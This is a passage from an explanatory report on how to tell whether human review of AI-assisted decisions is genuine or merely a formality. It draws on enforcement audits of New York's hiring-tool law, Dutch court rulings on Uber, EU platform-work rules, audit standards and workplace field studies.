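The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, and in a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they examined. They had a larger sample and counted audits, each with many ratios, rather than individual ratios, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to.

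### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city had received very few real complaints, but since most test calls failed to get through, that low number is not evidence that employers were complying.

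The Comptroller's staff then repeated some of the DCWP's work. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the bias auditors' independence and about the data. These were not confirmed violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison provides no evidence about employers that had published no audit.

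The DCWP's staff did not use the department's formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though they could have. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve training, interview employers, and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt's firm carries out bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, though their account largely agrees with DLA Piper's.

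### Reviews that a court called symbolic

A court can require a company to support its claims about human review. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted information about the systems that managed them, and part of their right to it depended on whether the companies had made decisions entirely by automated means. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income.

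Uber replied that employees on a risk team in Krakow had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court Chambers). Uber had given the court no examples of the team's work or figures for the cases it had handled, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

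Uber held the records of its employees' work and had not shown that their reviews amounted to more than a formality, so the court did not need to establish that the employees had read nothing. The company could have produced case notes, the reviewers' qualifications, and the number of fraud warnings they had dismissed. The reviewers' lack of contact with drivers also matters because a pattern that looks like fraud can have an innocent explanation. A driver with a string of cancelled trips may have had a faulty phone, which a reviewer in another country could not know without asking.

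The Ola case concerned a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information across the three cases. The court also held that companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Drivers who can get such explanations are more likely to spot a mistake that the reviewers missed.

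In a newer Dutch case, the claimant organisation WIE International brought a collective action in 2026 alleging that Uber breaks the GDPR by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and choosing who is offered it. These allegations are unproven. If a platform makes such decisions within seconds, people can realistically oversee only the rules and the pattern of results.

### Oversight and consultation on work platforms

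The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) covers both individual decisions and the system as a whole. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as taxi and delivery platforms. Its main duties on human participation are in Articles 10, 11 and 13:

- A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any decision that is equally harmful.
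- The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and request a review of it. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.
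- The platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before it introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially changes their use. The representatives may use an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay reasonable costs.

The protection from dismissal is unusual, and it is valuable because Polish job-centre clerks said they left the software's profiles unchanged partly because they feared a supervisor's reaction. But a team like the one in Krakow could meet the rule that a person must take the decision on paper, and an inspector would need the evidence that the Amsterdam court lacked.

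An inspector could check whether a consultation had any effect by comparing the platform's plan before and after it. Suppose the platform intends to suspend drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6, and the drivers' representatives object that one angry passenger can ruin a new driver's average. If the platform then exempts drivers with fewer than 50 ratings, the drivers influenced the rule.

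The EU gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Couriers' rights in practice depend on those national laws, so inspectors have to check what each country has adopted. It is too early to say whether the evaluations and consultations change what platforms do, and for now the directive is better evidence of what lawmakers expect than of how people participate.

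### Why auditors distrust a sign-off

Financial auditors have long distinguished between the design of a control, which is a procedure meant to prevent or detect errors, and its operation. A control is well designed if it would work when competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as intended. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. For example, even a perfect DCWP workbook could not improve reviews in which nobody used it. A Mondaq article applies this distinction to AI and warns against treating a policy of human review as proof that reviews happen.

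The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, addressed a similar problem in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The alert covers management review controls, such as a manager's monthly comparison of actual spending with the budget. The PCAOB's staff warned that a signature on such a review is by itself little or no evidence that the control works. An auditor should also find out what the manager expected to see, how large a difference would prompt questions, what the manager did about the differences, and whether the underlying data were reliable.

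An auditor can ask a hiring manager what would make them doubt a red score, when that last happened, and what they did next. A manager who reviews applications properly should be able to point to particular files, while one who only clicks through them will probably answer in generalities. A good answer isn't enough on its own, because people can describe a careful procedure that they seldom follow.

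The PCAOB's standard on auditing internal controls, AS 2201, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide:

| Test, from weakest to strongest | Example in hiring | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking the manager how they review red scores | The manager describes the policy instead of the practice |
| Observation | Watching the manager review applications | The manager takes more care while someone is watching |
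| Inspection of documents | Reading the manager's notes on rejected applicants | Someone wrote the notes without assessing the case |
| Reperformance | Repeating the review independently | The manager's result was right by luck or because the tool was right |

### How to repeat a review

Reperformance means that an auditor independently carries out a procedure that the organisation's own staff have already performed. For a decision made with AI, it could work as follows:

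1. The auditor draws a sample from each outcome group, including people whom the organisation rejected.
2. A qualified person receives the information that the original reviewer could have used at the time, without the AI output or the original decision.
3. That person decides each case by criteria set in advance and writes down the reasons.
4. The auditor compares the two decisions and asks the original reviewer about the differences, since the reviewer may have known something that the file does not contain.

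The second step matters because an auditor who sees the score may make the same mistake as the reviewer. The Comptroller's comparison with the DCWP was a simple form of reperformance. It gave much stronger evidence than the department's own record, which showed only that staff had completed 32 reviews.

Agreement between an auditor and the manager who reviews a tool's decisions is hard to interpret. If the tool is right about 95 of 100 rejections, a manager who approves them all unread will agree with a perfect auditor in 95 cases. A careful manager who corrects four of the five errors, and overrides nothing else, will agree in 99. The agreement rates are close, but the first manager's catch rate (the share of the tool's errors corrected) is 0% and the second's is 80%.

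Small random samples are also unlikely to expose rubber-stamping. Suppose managers approve 10% of rejections unread and the tool is wrong in 5% of rejections, read or unread. Only one rejection in 200 is both unread and wrong, so an auditor who repeats 25 reviews has about a 12% chance of finding at least one. Auditors can search more efficiently by concentrating on cases where the tool is likely to be wrong, such as applicants with unusual careers or foreign qualifications, as long as they do not present the result as an average for all applicants.

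Qualified people also disagree with each other, particularly about who would be best for a job, so the auditor can have two people independently repeat each review. If they agree with each other in 80% of cases and with the original reviewer in 79%, the auditor has no reason from this comparison to think the original reviewer did worse.

### When auditors and inspectors use AI

Auditors who use AI can give its evidence too little weight, as well as accept its mistakes. In the best-known experiment, *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues asked auditors to evaluate a company's estimate of a complex item in its accounts. The auditors received evidence that contradicted the estimate, either from their firm's AI system or from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections, especially when the company had based its estimate on relatively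 objective data.

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from a computer. If an AI flags a company's figure and the auditor accepts the figure anyway, a log would record an override. But the auditor may have deferred to the company's managers, whose figures an auditor is supposed to question. An audit firm should therefore record whose judgment replaced the AI's, as well as how often auditors overrode it.

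The experiment predates the language models that audit firms now use, and it did not test whether auditors noticed when the AI was wrong. *Control Issues* (2024), a follow-up by Commerford and other colleagues, examined how letting auditors give input to an AI system affects their reliance on it. Greater reliance would improve an audit only if auditors relied on the system in the right cases.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) examined 36 large audit firms and found that those investing more in AI had somewhat fewer clients that later had to correct their published accounts, and employed fewer accountants a few years later. The results are encouraging about quality and efficiency, but better software could have produced both without any change in how carefully auditors checked its work.

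There is little evidence on auditors who use language models to summarise contracts or draft findings. The court reviewers described earlier did well at a similar task, but they were checking documents against specific legal requirements. An auditor who reads a summary of 200 contracts may find it harder to notice that an important clause is missing. An audit firm could test this by removing a known clause from some summaries and counting how many auditors go back to the contract.

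There is even less evidence on safety and labour inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used records from an American programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years and that better targeting, including by machine learning, could have prevented about twice as many. But they simulated the targeting afterwards, so no inspector had to decide whether to follow the software. The study therefore cannot show whether inspectors' judgment would have improved the software's choices or made them worse.

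Agencies with tools like those in Norway and Albania could investigate this during their ordinary work. Inspectors usually find violations only in the companies they visit, so an agency could reserve some visits for companies that the software ranks low. Inspectors would choose half of these companies, and the agency would pick the rest at random. If inspectors found serious violations in 30% of the companies they chose and 10% of those picked at random, they would be contributing knowledge that the software lacked.

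## What participants report and what observers see

An inspector may have a good reason to skip a company that the software ranked high, but the agency's records seldom include it. Researchers can ask her for the reason or watch her work. Surveys are cheap and reach many people. Watching takes much longer, but it reveals things that people forget, take for granted or would rather not mention.

### What patients say about a consultation

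Medical researchers were measuring patients' participation long before hospitals used AI. They call it shared decision-making, which means that clinician and patient choose a treatment together, using what the clinician knows about the options and what the patient knows about their own priorities. Three instruments are common:

| Instrument | Who answers | What it asks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
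| SDM-Q-9 | The patient | Nine statements, for example that the doctor explained there were different options | 0 to 5 each, with the total converted to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| CollaboRATE | The patient | Three questions about how much effort staff made to explain, to listen and to act on what matters to the patient | 0 to 9 each |
| OPTION-5 | A trained observer, usually from a recording | Five things the clinician may do, such as asking for the patient's preferences | 0 to 4 each, with the total converted to a scale of 0 to 100 |

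In *The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE*, Barr, Thompson and colleagues (2014) present the shortest of these as a practical measure they developed in consultation with patients. One of its questions, as worded in *Shared decision making and associated factors among patients with psychotic disorders*, is how much effort staff made "to help you understand your health issues". Researchers either average the three answers or calculate the top score, which is the share of patients who answer 9 to every question. A patient who answers 9, 9 and 8 has an average of 8.7 but isn't counted in that share.

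Researchers use the top score because patients tend to rate their clinicians very highly. So many answers are near the maximum that the measure has little room to show an improvement, a problem called a ceiling effect. *Discrepancy in Ratings of Shared Decision Making Between Patients and Health Professionals* reports top scores alongside the totals for this reason. However, the top score misses improvements that stop short of the maximum, such as when a patient's answers rise from 2 to 8.

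Patients may give high ratings because they are grateful, or because they don't know what the doctor left out, such as an alternative treatment. An observer using OPTION-5 would notice the omission but cannot tell what the patient understood or had already decided at home. Clinicians often score low on OPTION-5, so a hospital could look excellent in patient ratings and poor on OPTION-5.

Even the two patient questionnaires, CollaboRATE and the SDM-Q-9, agree less than expected. *Translation and Psychometric Evaluation in Cancer Care of the German Version* found a correlation of 0.47 between them, while the researchers had expected 0.7. This means that scores on one questionnaire account for about 22% of the variation in scores on the other. A hospital should therefore choose one questionnaire before a trial begins and keep to it, instead of reporting whichever gives the better result.

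### When the doctor never opens the tool

Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, used CollaboRATE to test whether an AI tool changed how doctors and patients talked. They studied 76 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For a random half, doctors could open the tool's estimate of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. The researchers hoped the estimate would prompt doctors to discuss what the patient wanted to do if the kidney failed, such as starting dialysis or seeking another transplant.

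After a year, 39% of patients in the AI group and 40% in the control group recalled such a conversation. CollaboRATE scores did not differ either. They had averaged 7.83 out of 9 at the start, so they could rise by at most 1.17 points.

The tool predicted transplant failure well, and would have correctly ranked a patient whose transplant failed within the year against one whose transplant did not about 92% of the time. But in a survey afterwards, one doctor reported using it at every visit and all the others at no more than 30% of visits. The trial is therefore evidence that making the estimate available was not enough, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors used it. The patients' questionnaires alone could not have shown whether the estimate didn't help or doctors rarely used it.

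Osmanodja and colleagues also asked patients what role they wanted in the decision and what role they actually had. At the start, 48% wanted to make the final choice, 44% wanted to share it and 8% wanted to leave it to the doctor. On average, decisions were slightly more doctor-led than patients preferred. This comparison is more informative than a satisfaction score because a patient who wanted to leave the choice to the doctor, and did, has not been let down. The knee osteoarthritis trials described earlier also measured whether patients received the treatment they preferred.

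None of the three instruments mentions AI. They measure the patient's participation in the conversation, not the doctor's judgment of the AI output. A doctor can therefore listen carefully to a patient, receive three nines, and then copy the software's recommendation without considering whether it is right. A hospital could partly fill the gap by also asking patients whether anyone told them about the AI's estimate and whether anything they said changed the plan.

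### Asking reviewers how hard they thought

Reviewers have no equivalent questionnaire with an established record. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) found no validated scale for people's cognitive engagement when they use AI tools, so it used four new questions about effort and attention. The answers were consistent with one another, which suggests that the questions measure the same thing, but that might be how diligent people believe they are rather than how engaged they were.

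In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, presented at a workshop in June 2025, Fischer and Schraffenberger proposed a more general scale. They object that researchers usually judge decision support by the final decision and neglect how the person reached it. They collected seven existing questionnaires, mostly from education and healthcare, and adapted some of the questions. For example, a statement for students about comparing different concepts became a statement for reviewers about comparing different options. Other suggested items include "I feel in control of the decision" and statements that the system helped the reviewer explore alternatives or assess their own habits of thinking.

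To develop such a scale, researchers first collect possible questions, then build and shorten the questionnaire, and finally test whether it is reliable and measures what it should. Fischer and Schraffenberger have done part of the first phase, so an organisation could use their questions for a discussion with staff but should not report the answers as a measurement.

The wording of the items also needs more thought. An item can say "I evaluated the machine recommendation" or that the system helped the reviewer evaluate it. Fischer and Schraffenberger prefer the second wording, which makes sense for comparing software designs but not for measuring participation. A nurse who has just examined a patient may correctly dismiss a sepsis warning without any help from the software. She would have to disagree with most of the items, and her low score would make her appear disengaged even though she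 had used good judgment.

They also suggest using the finished scale as a checklist to remind people to consider alternatives. That could be useful, but reviewers who expect the questions may behave differently, so an organisation should not use the same questions both to prompt its reviewers and to measure how they work unprompted. The most direct way to validate the scale would be to compare reviewers' scores with their catch rates. If high scorers caught no more wrong outputs than low scorers, the scale would be measuring something other than effective checking.

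### What managers and workers report

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD paper, reports the largest recent survey of people who make decisions with such tools at work. More than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States answered questions about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Not all of this software uses AI.

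Sixty percent of the managers said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, which they mostly attributed to more information, speed and autonomy. But 28% of those using the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. The difficulty following the logic matters more for participation, because a manager who cannot follow a recommendation is less likely to notice what is wrong with it. The managers' reports of improvement are weak evidence that their decisions got better, since nobody checked the decisions and managers seldom learn how a different choice would have turned out.

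Managers reported that almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives about the tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* puts the figure at 63% and adds that firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and campaigns for stronger rules, but its point is a good reason for surveys to ask whom the employer consulted and what changed as a result.

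Employees also report less exposure to these tools than managers' answers suggest. In the European countries that the OECD surveyed, 79% of managers said their firm used at least one such tool. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey of workers, 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one set their hours. Both surveys could be right, because a firm counts as a user even if it has only one tool in one department, and the OECD's list has 15 kinds of tool. Some employees may also not know that software is involved.

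An American survey comes closer to measuring whether workers can challenge decisions. For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), YouGov asked 1,634 union members in early 2025 whether their contract gave them certain rights over electronic monitoring and automated tools, including a right to dispute decisions based on the data. The members also rated how far they agreed that they had "meaningful input" into the use of technology in their work.

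Thirty-eight percent of members agreed that they had input and 34% disagreed, and the most common answer was "strongly disagree". Members who reported more contract rights also felt they had more input. Each additional right was associated with an increase of 0.31 points on a five-point scale, or 0.21 after adjusting for members' backgrounds, industries and unions, according to Equitable Growth. The rights to be notified, to receive an explanation, to access the data and to correct it were all linked to a greater sense of influence, but the right to dispute a decision was not.

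This does not show that a right to dispute is useless, because the survey asked about the use of technology in general. A worker may be able to overturn an unfair warning and still have no say over which monitoring software the employer buys. To learn about individual decisions, it would be better to ask whether the worker had disputed one in the past year, who reviewed it and whether it changed. This survey also recorded what members believed about their contracts, and 42% did not know whether theirs covered these tools. That matters for participation because workers are unlikely to use a right they don't know they have.

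### What people can't report about themselves

Self-report is the best source for some parts of opportunity. Only the reviewer knows whether they felt free to disagree, feared a supervisor's reaction or believed that overriding would make them personally liable. An anonymous survey can also find disagreements that the log records as agreement. For example, 15 of 50 reviewers might say that in the past month they left an output unchanged although they thought it was wrong, and ten of those 15 might say they did so because managers track overrides.

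The same survey could not show how many outputs were wrong. Some of the 15 may have been mistaken, and the other 35 may have missed errors. Nobody can report an error they did not notice, which is why the programmers described earlier could be confident about code with a hidden defect. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-assessment for people who hand over their thinking to AI, acknowledges that someone whose critical thinking has declined may also have become worse at noticing the decline.

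Self-reports also depend on memory. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of software engineers who work with AI coding assistants, warns that people's accounts become less reliable when researchers ask long after the event. Its questions covered how well engineers could recall, understand, analyse and evaluate what had happened in the session. An employer could similarly ask a manager, ten minutes after a rejection, what the applicant's last job was. A wrong answer wouldn't prove that the manager had skipped the file, but this question is harder to bluff through than one asking managers to rate their own thoroughness.

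Interviews let people explain their answers, but people often describe what they expect instead of what they do. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Most did not expect to lose autonomy. One doctor said that if the AI disagreed with their diagnosis, it "would definitely influence me" by making them uncertain. Some thought hospitals or insurers might press doctors to follow the AI to save money.

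The interviews lasted between 14 and 34 minutes and were a trial run for the questions. Half of the 22 themes had little or nothing to do with autonomy. The doctors' views on the future are useful for deciding what to investigate, but a researcher would have to watch the doctors prescribe, or check their prescriptions, to learn whether the AI had changed their decisions.

### Radiologists in three departments

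For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed and interviewed radiologists in three departments of one large American hospital. Each department used an AI tool for a different task: finding breast cancer, finding lung cancer, or estimating a child's age from an image of the bones.

In all three departments, the AI's results often conflicted with the radiologist's initial judgment and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Those looking for lung cancer regularly used the AI's results in their final judgment by working out how each result related to what they had seen themselves, a practice Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation". Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and did not use the AI's results in their decisions.

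The evidence was the sequence of events in each case. An observer who knows the radiologist's first impression can see how the radiologist responds to a different AI result, such as by returning to the image, and can then compare the final report with the first impression and the AI result. A log of final reports would not show how the radiologist responded.

"Engaged" here means engaged with the AI. A radiologist who studies the image, reaches a conclusion and disregards the software has still participated fully in the patient's diagnosis. Disregarding the tool may waste the hospital's money, but that is a different problem from rubber-stamping. The study also did not measure whether the lung radiologists' method made their diagnoses more accurate.

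The departments were in the same hospital and their specialists shared a profession, so comparing them shows that buying a tool and keeping a specialist in charge does not determine how the specialist will use the tool. But the departments also had different tools and tasks, so the comparison cannot show why the lung radiologists behaved differently.

### The nurses between the score and the doctor

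In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied Sepsis Watch, a prediction system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Nurses from a rapid-response team monitored the risk scores of patients in the emergency department and phoned the doctor about those at high risk. The doctor then decided what to do.

The nurses' formal role was to pass information from the system to doctors, but they also had to make its warnings acceptable. The doctors had seen the patients and the nurses had not, and raising a possible diagnosis with a doctor went against the usual hierarchy. The nurses looked through patients' records for context and worked out how to speak to doctors who might resent the call. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because it mends the disruption that a new technology causes, and they argue that the system depended on this largely invisible work.

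A hypothetical warning shows how an observer's notes can change the meaning of a log:

| Time | What the observer sees | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The patient's score passes the threshold | Warning issued |
| 14:04 | The nurse reads the chart and finds a recent operation that could explain some of the readings | Chart opened |
| 14:10 | The nurse learns that the doctor is resuscitating another patient and decides to wait | Nothing |
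| 14:19 | The nurse calls and mentions the operation, and the doctor orders one blood test before deciding on antibiotics | Doctor notified, test ordered |

A manager reading the log would see a 17-minute delay and an incomplete response. The observer sees two people assessing the case, and also a risk that isn't visible in the log, which is that nobody else was available to examine the patient while the doctor was busy. If the hospital set a target of calling within five minutes, the nurse would probably call without reading the chart first. Notification times in the log would fall, but the calls would be less useful to the doctor.

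Informal work like this also makes it hard to tell what the AI contributed. If the hospital reassigned the experienced nurses and sent the warnings straight to doctors, the results might change even with the same software.

### Why call workers disagree with a score

For *Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County about how they used the system and observed them handling reports. The workers considered how each allegation fitted the family's circumstances, which the model could not do. This may be why they were less likely to follow miscalculated risk scores.

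The workers had been told little about how the model reached its scores. Some tried to guess the score before it appeared and learned from the difference. These guesses were informal first judgments that no log recorded. Workers also described pressures within the agency that affected how readily they disagreed with the tool.

The most important finding for interpreting overrides is that the model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while the workers were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. A worker could therefore believe that a high score was accurate and still decide against an investigation because the current report described no danger. If the child was later removed, an auditor who judged the decision by that outcome would count it as a mistake, even though the worker had been assessing the child's immediate safety.

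In a companion study, "Why Do I Care What's Similar?" (2022), Kawakami and colleagues showed workers sketches of possible changes to the tool and discussed their reactions. Such sketches help people describe needs they might not mention in an ordinary interview. They cannot show whether a change would improve decisions, because people can like a feature and then use it badly.

### Reviewers who redo the work

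People may also misunderstand what reviewing requires. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI's marks on university tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience in groups of three and designed a better screen on paper.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have enough time to do this and that it saved no work. One psychologist blamed the layout, which looked like ordinary grading and led them back into "old habits". Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless, and some were unsure who would be responsible for a mistake.

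They then looked for ways to check only some of the answers. Their suggestions included checking extreme marks, answers the AI was least confident about, and answers from students who had narrowly failed. Each method would miss some errors. Starting with the least confident marks, for example, could miss wrong marks that the AI gave with high confidence.

Participants' feelings about the students also affected what they looked for. One participant checked answers that had received full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students the AI had marked too harshly and was happier with the task, explaining that "Too many points do not hurt the student". If reviewers generally feel this way, they will catch more errors that harm students than errors that favour them, and a single catch rate for both kinds of error would hide the difference.

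Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only one for finishing the whole task. This would remove meaningless clicks, but nobody would have assessed many of the individual marks. If the marks were significant decisions, that would fail the ICO's criteria. The participants had found a conflict between keeping the workload manageable and requiring a reviewer for every case.

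The workshops did not measure how many wrong marks participants caught. No student's grade depended on the task, and reviewers who check marks every week as part of their job might develop better methods. Faas and colleagues can show what confuses or discourages a new reviewer, and an organisation could run a similar exercise to find this out before it introduces a tool.

### How far one workplace generalises

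People may work more carefully when a researcher sits beside them, and asking them to explain their reasoning aloud can make them reason more. An observer who stays for weeks will probably see more ordinary behaviour than one who visits for a morning, but comparing logged times from observed and unobserved days is a better check. If a manager spends a median of four minutes per application on observed days and 90 seconds on other days with similar files, the observer has mostly recorded how the manager can work rather than how they usually work.

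The choice of workplace can also bias what observers see, because employers must agree to let researchers in, and those with something to hide are less likely to agree. Within a workplace, managers may suggest the most enthusiastic department or the quietest shift. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing shifts at random and including busy ones, when pressure from targets is most visible.

A study of a single site can show that something happens and how. After Elish and Watkins's study, nobody can assume that a warning system works without people who make its warnings usable. But the study does not show how many hospitals depend on such work, and Duke is not typical of hospitals that buy these systems because it helped develop its own. Kawakami and colleagues likewise studied one agency with an unusually well-known tool. Their explanation of why workers disagreed with scores probably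 applies wherever a model predicts something other than what the reviewer has to decide, but the amount of disagreement could be quite different elsewhere.

Observation is also a poor way to estimate how often rare events occur. If a researcher watches 30 decisions and sees no rubber-stamping, the true rate could still be about 10%. As a rule of thumb, when an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% uncertainty range for its rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Thirty decisions by the same manager on the same afternoon are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 decisions, which would take a long time to observe in person but is a small number for a log.

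## How to design a case study that separates the three

When an organisation introduces an AI tool, it often makes other changes around the same time. A hospital may install the software, add a confirmation screen and set a target for response times. If the figures then improve, any of these changes could be responsible. Researchers can distinguish between participation, speed and compliance as explanations if they write down beforehand what each one predicts and collect data on the outcomes where the predictions differ.

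Few studies have done this in real workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### What each explanation predicts

| Measure | More participation | More speed only | More paperwork only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Up or down | Down | Unchanged or up |
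| Sign-offs | Unchanged or up | Unchanged | Up |
| Catch rate | Up | Unchanged or down | Unchanged |
| False override rate | Unchanged or down | Unchanged or down | Unchanged |
| Right first judgments that survive a wrong AI output | More | Unchanged or fewer | Unchanged |
| Outcomes changed by affected people's input | More, if they had something relevant to add | Unchanged or fewer | Unchanged, even if more people receive a notice |

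Time and sign-offs hardly help to identify participation, because participation is compatible with almost any result on either measure. The catch rate and the false override rate are much more informative when read together. If both rise, reviewers may only have become more suspicious, and if both fall, they are probably accepting more outputs of every kind.

Results can also be mixed. Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on each of 100 cases, 20 of which are difficult. With a new tool, the reviewer spends three minutes on each easy case and 12 on each difficult one. The average falls to 4.8 minutes, which suggests that the reviewer only got faster, but the time spent on difficult cases has doubled. If the catch rate for those cases also rises, the reviewer has used some of the saved time for judgment. Researchers should therefore sort cases by difficulty before the study begins, using information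 that doesn't depend on the AI.

An AI model's measured accuracy can rise even when the model hasn't changed. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who outline organs and tumours on scans, warns of automation bias when this happens while radiologists spend less time adjusting the model's outlines. One likely reason for the rise is that radiologists correct the model less and the hospital then treats their final outlines as the right answers. The answer key in a case study should therefore come from people who have not seen the AI output.

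### Baselines and staggered introduction

Ideally, researchers start collecting data several months before reviewers see the tool. If the tool runs with its output hidden during that period, researchers can find the cases it got wrong and check what people decided without it. Cusacovich and colleagues used hidden suggestions in this way in their simulated consultations. An organisation that already uses a tool can hide its output in a random sample of cases, provided this is safe for the people affected.

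Comparing results before and after a tool is introduced is weak evidence because other things change too. For example, infections rise in winter, and a fall in vacancies brings more applicants. Researchers can address this with a stepped-wedge design, in which different sites introduce the tool on different dates, in random order. In *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, a trial that did not involve AI, ten hospitals worked as usual for 24 weeks. The hospitals then switched to the new procedure one at a time, two weeks apart. At most points during the switch, researchers could compare hospitals that had changed with hospitals that had not.

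Every site eventually gets the tool, which makes managers more willing to take part. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a Brazilian trial that will switch whole cities to AI assistance in turn, gives this as one reason for the design.

To separate the three explanations, an organisation should also introduce the tool and the paperwork at different times:

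| Site | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither | AI tool | Tool and sign-off form |
| B | Neither | Sign-off form | Tool and sign-off form |
| C | Neither | Neither | Tool and sign-off form |

In months 4 to 6, site A uses the tool alone, site B uses the form alone and site C uses neither. The organisation should draw lots to decide which site takes which place in the schedule, and keep productivity targets the same at all three. With so few sites, however, one resignation or flu outbreak could still distort the result. The Korean trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* had only four hospitals, and its first results are expected to be submitted in 2027.

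An organisation with a single site can randomise days instead. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage of chest X-rays or to routine care. This design works well for measuring speed but less well for judgment, because what a radiologist learns from the tool on Monday may affect how they read X-rays on Tuesday.

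### Random order of output and first judgment

Within a site, the software can randomly assign each case so that the reviewer either sees the AI output immediately or records a judgment first. If reviewers accept 60% of wrong outputs when they see the output first and 40% when they record their own judgment first, the difference of 20 percentage points is due to the order, apart from chance variation.

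Researchers need to report this comparison separately for wrong and correct outputs. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first, 82% when they gave their own opinion first and 75% without AI. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the AI first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so its advice was usually good, and the average scores can't show which order helps people notice when it is wrong.

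*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and examining changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. It also describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. People can therefore affect an AI's output before it appears, so when they collect the data, the case study should record who collected it and how.

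### Planting errors in live work

A good tool can take years to make enough mistakes to study, so researchers plant some. The most useful precedent comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. They had consented to take part, but none reported recognising a planted examination.

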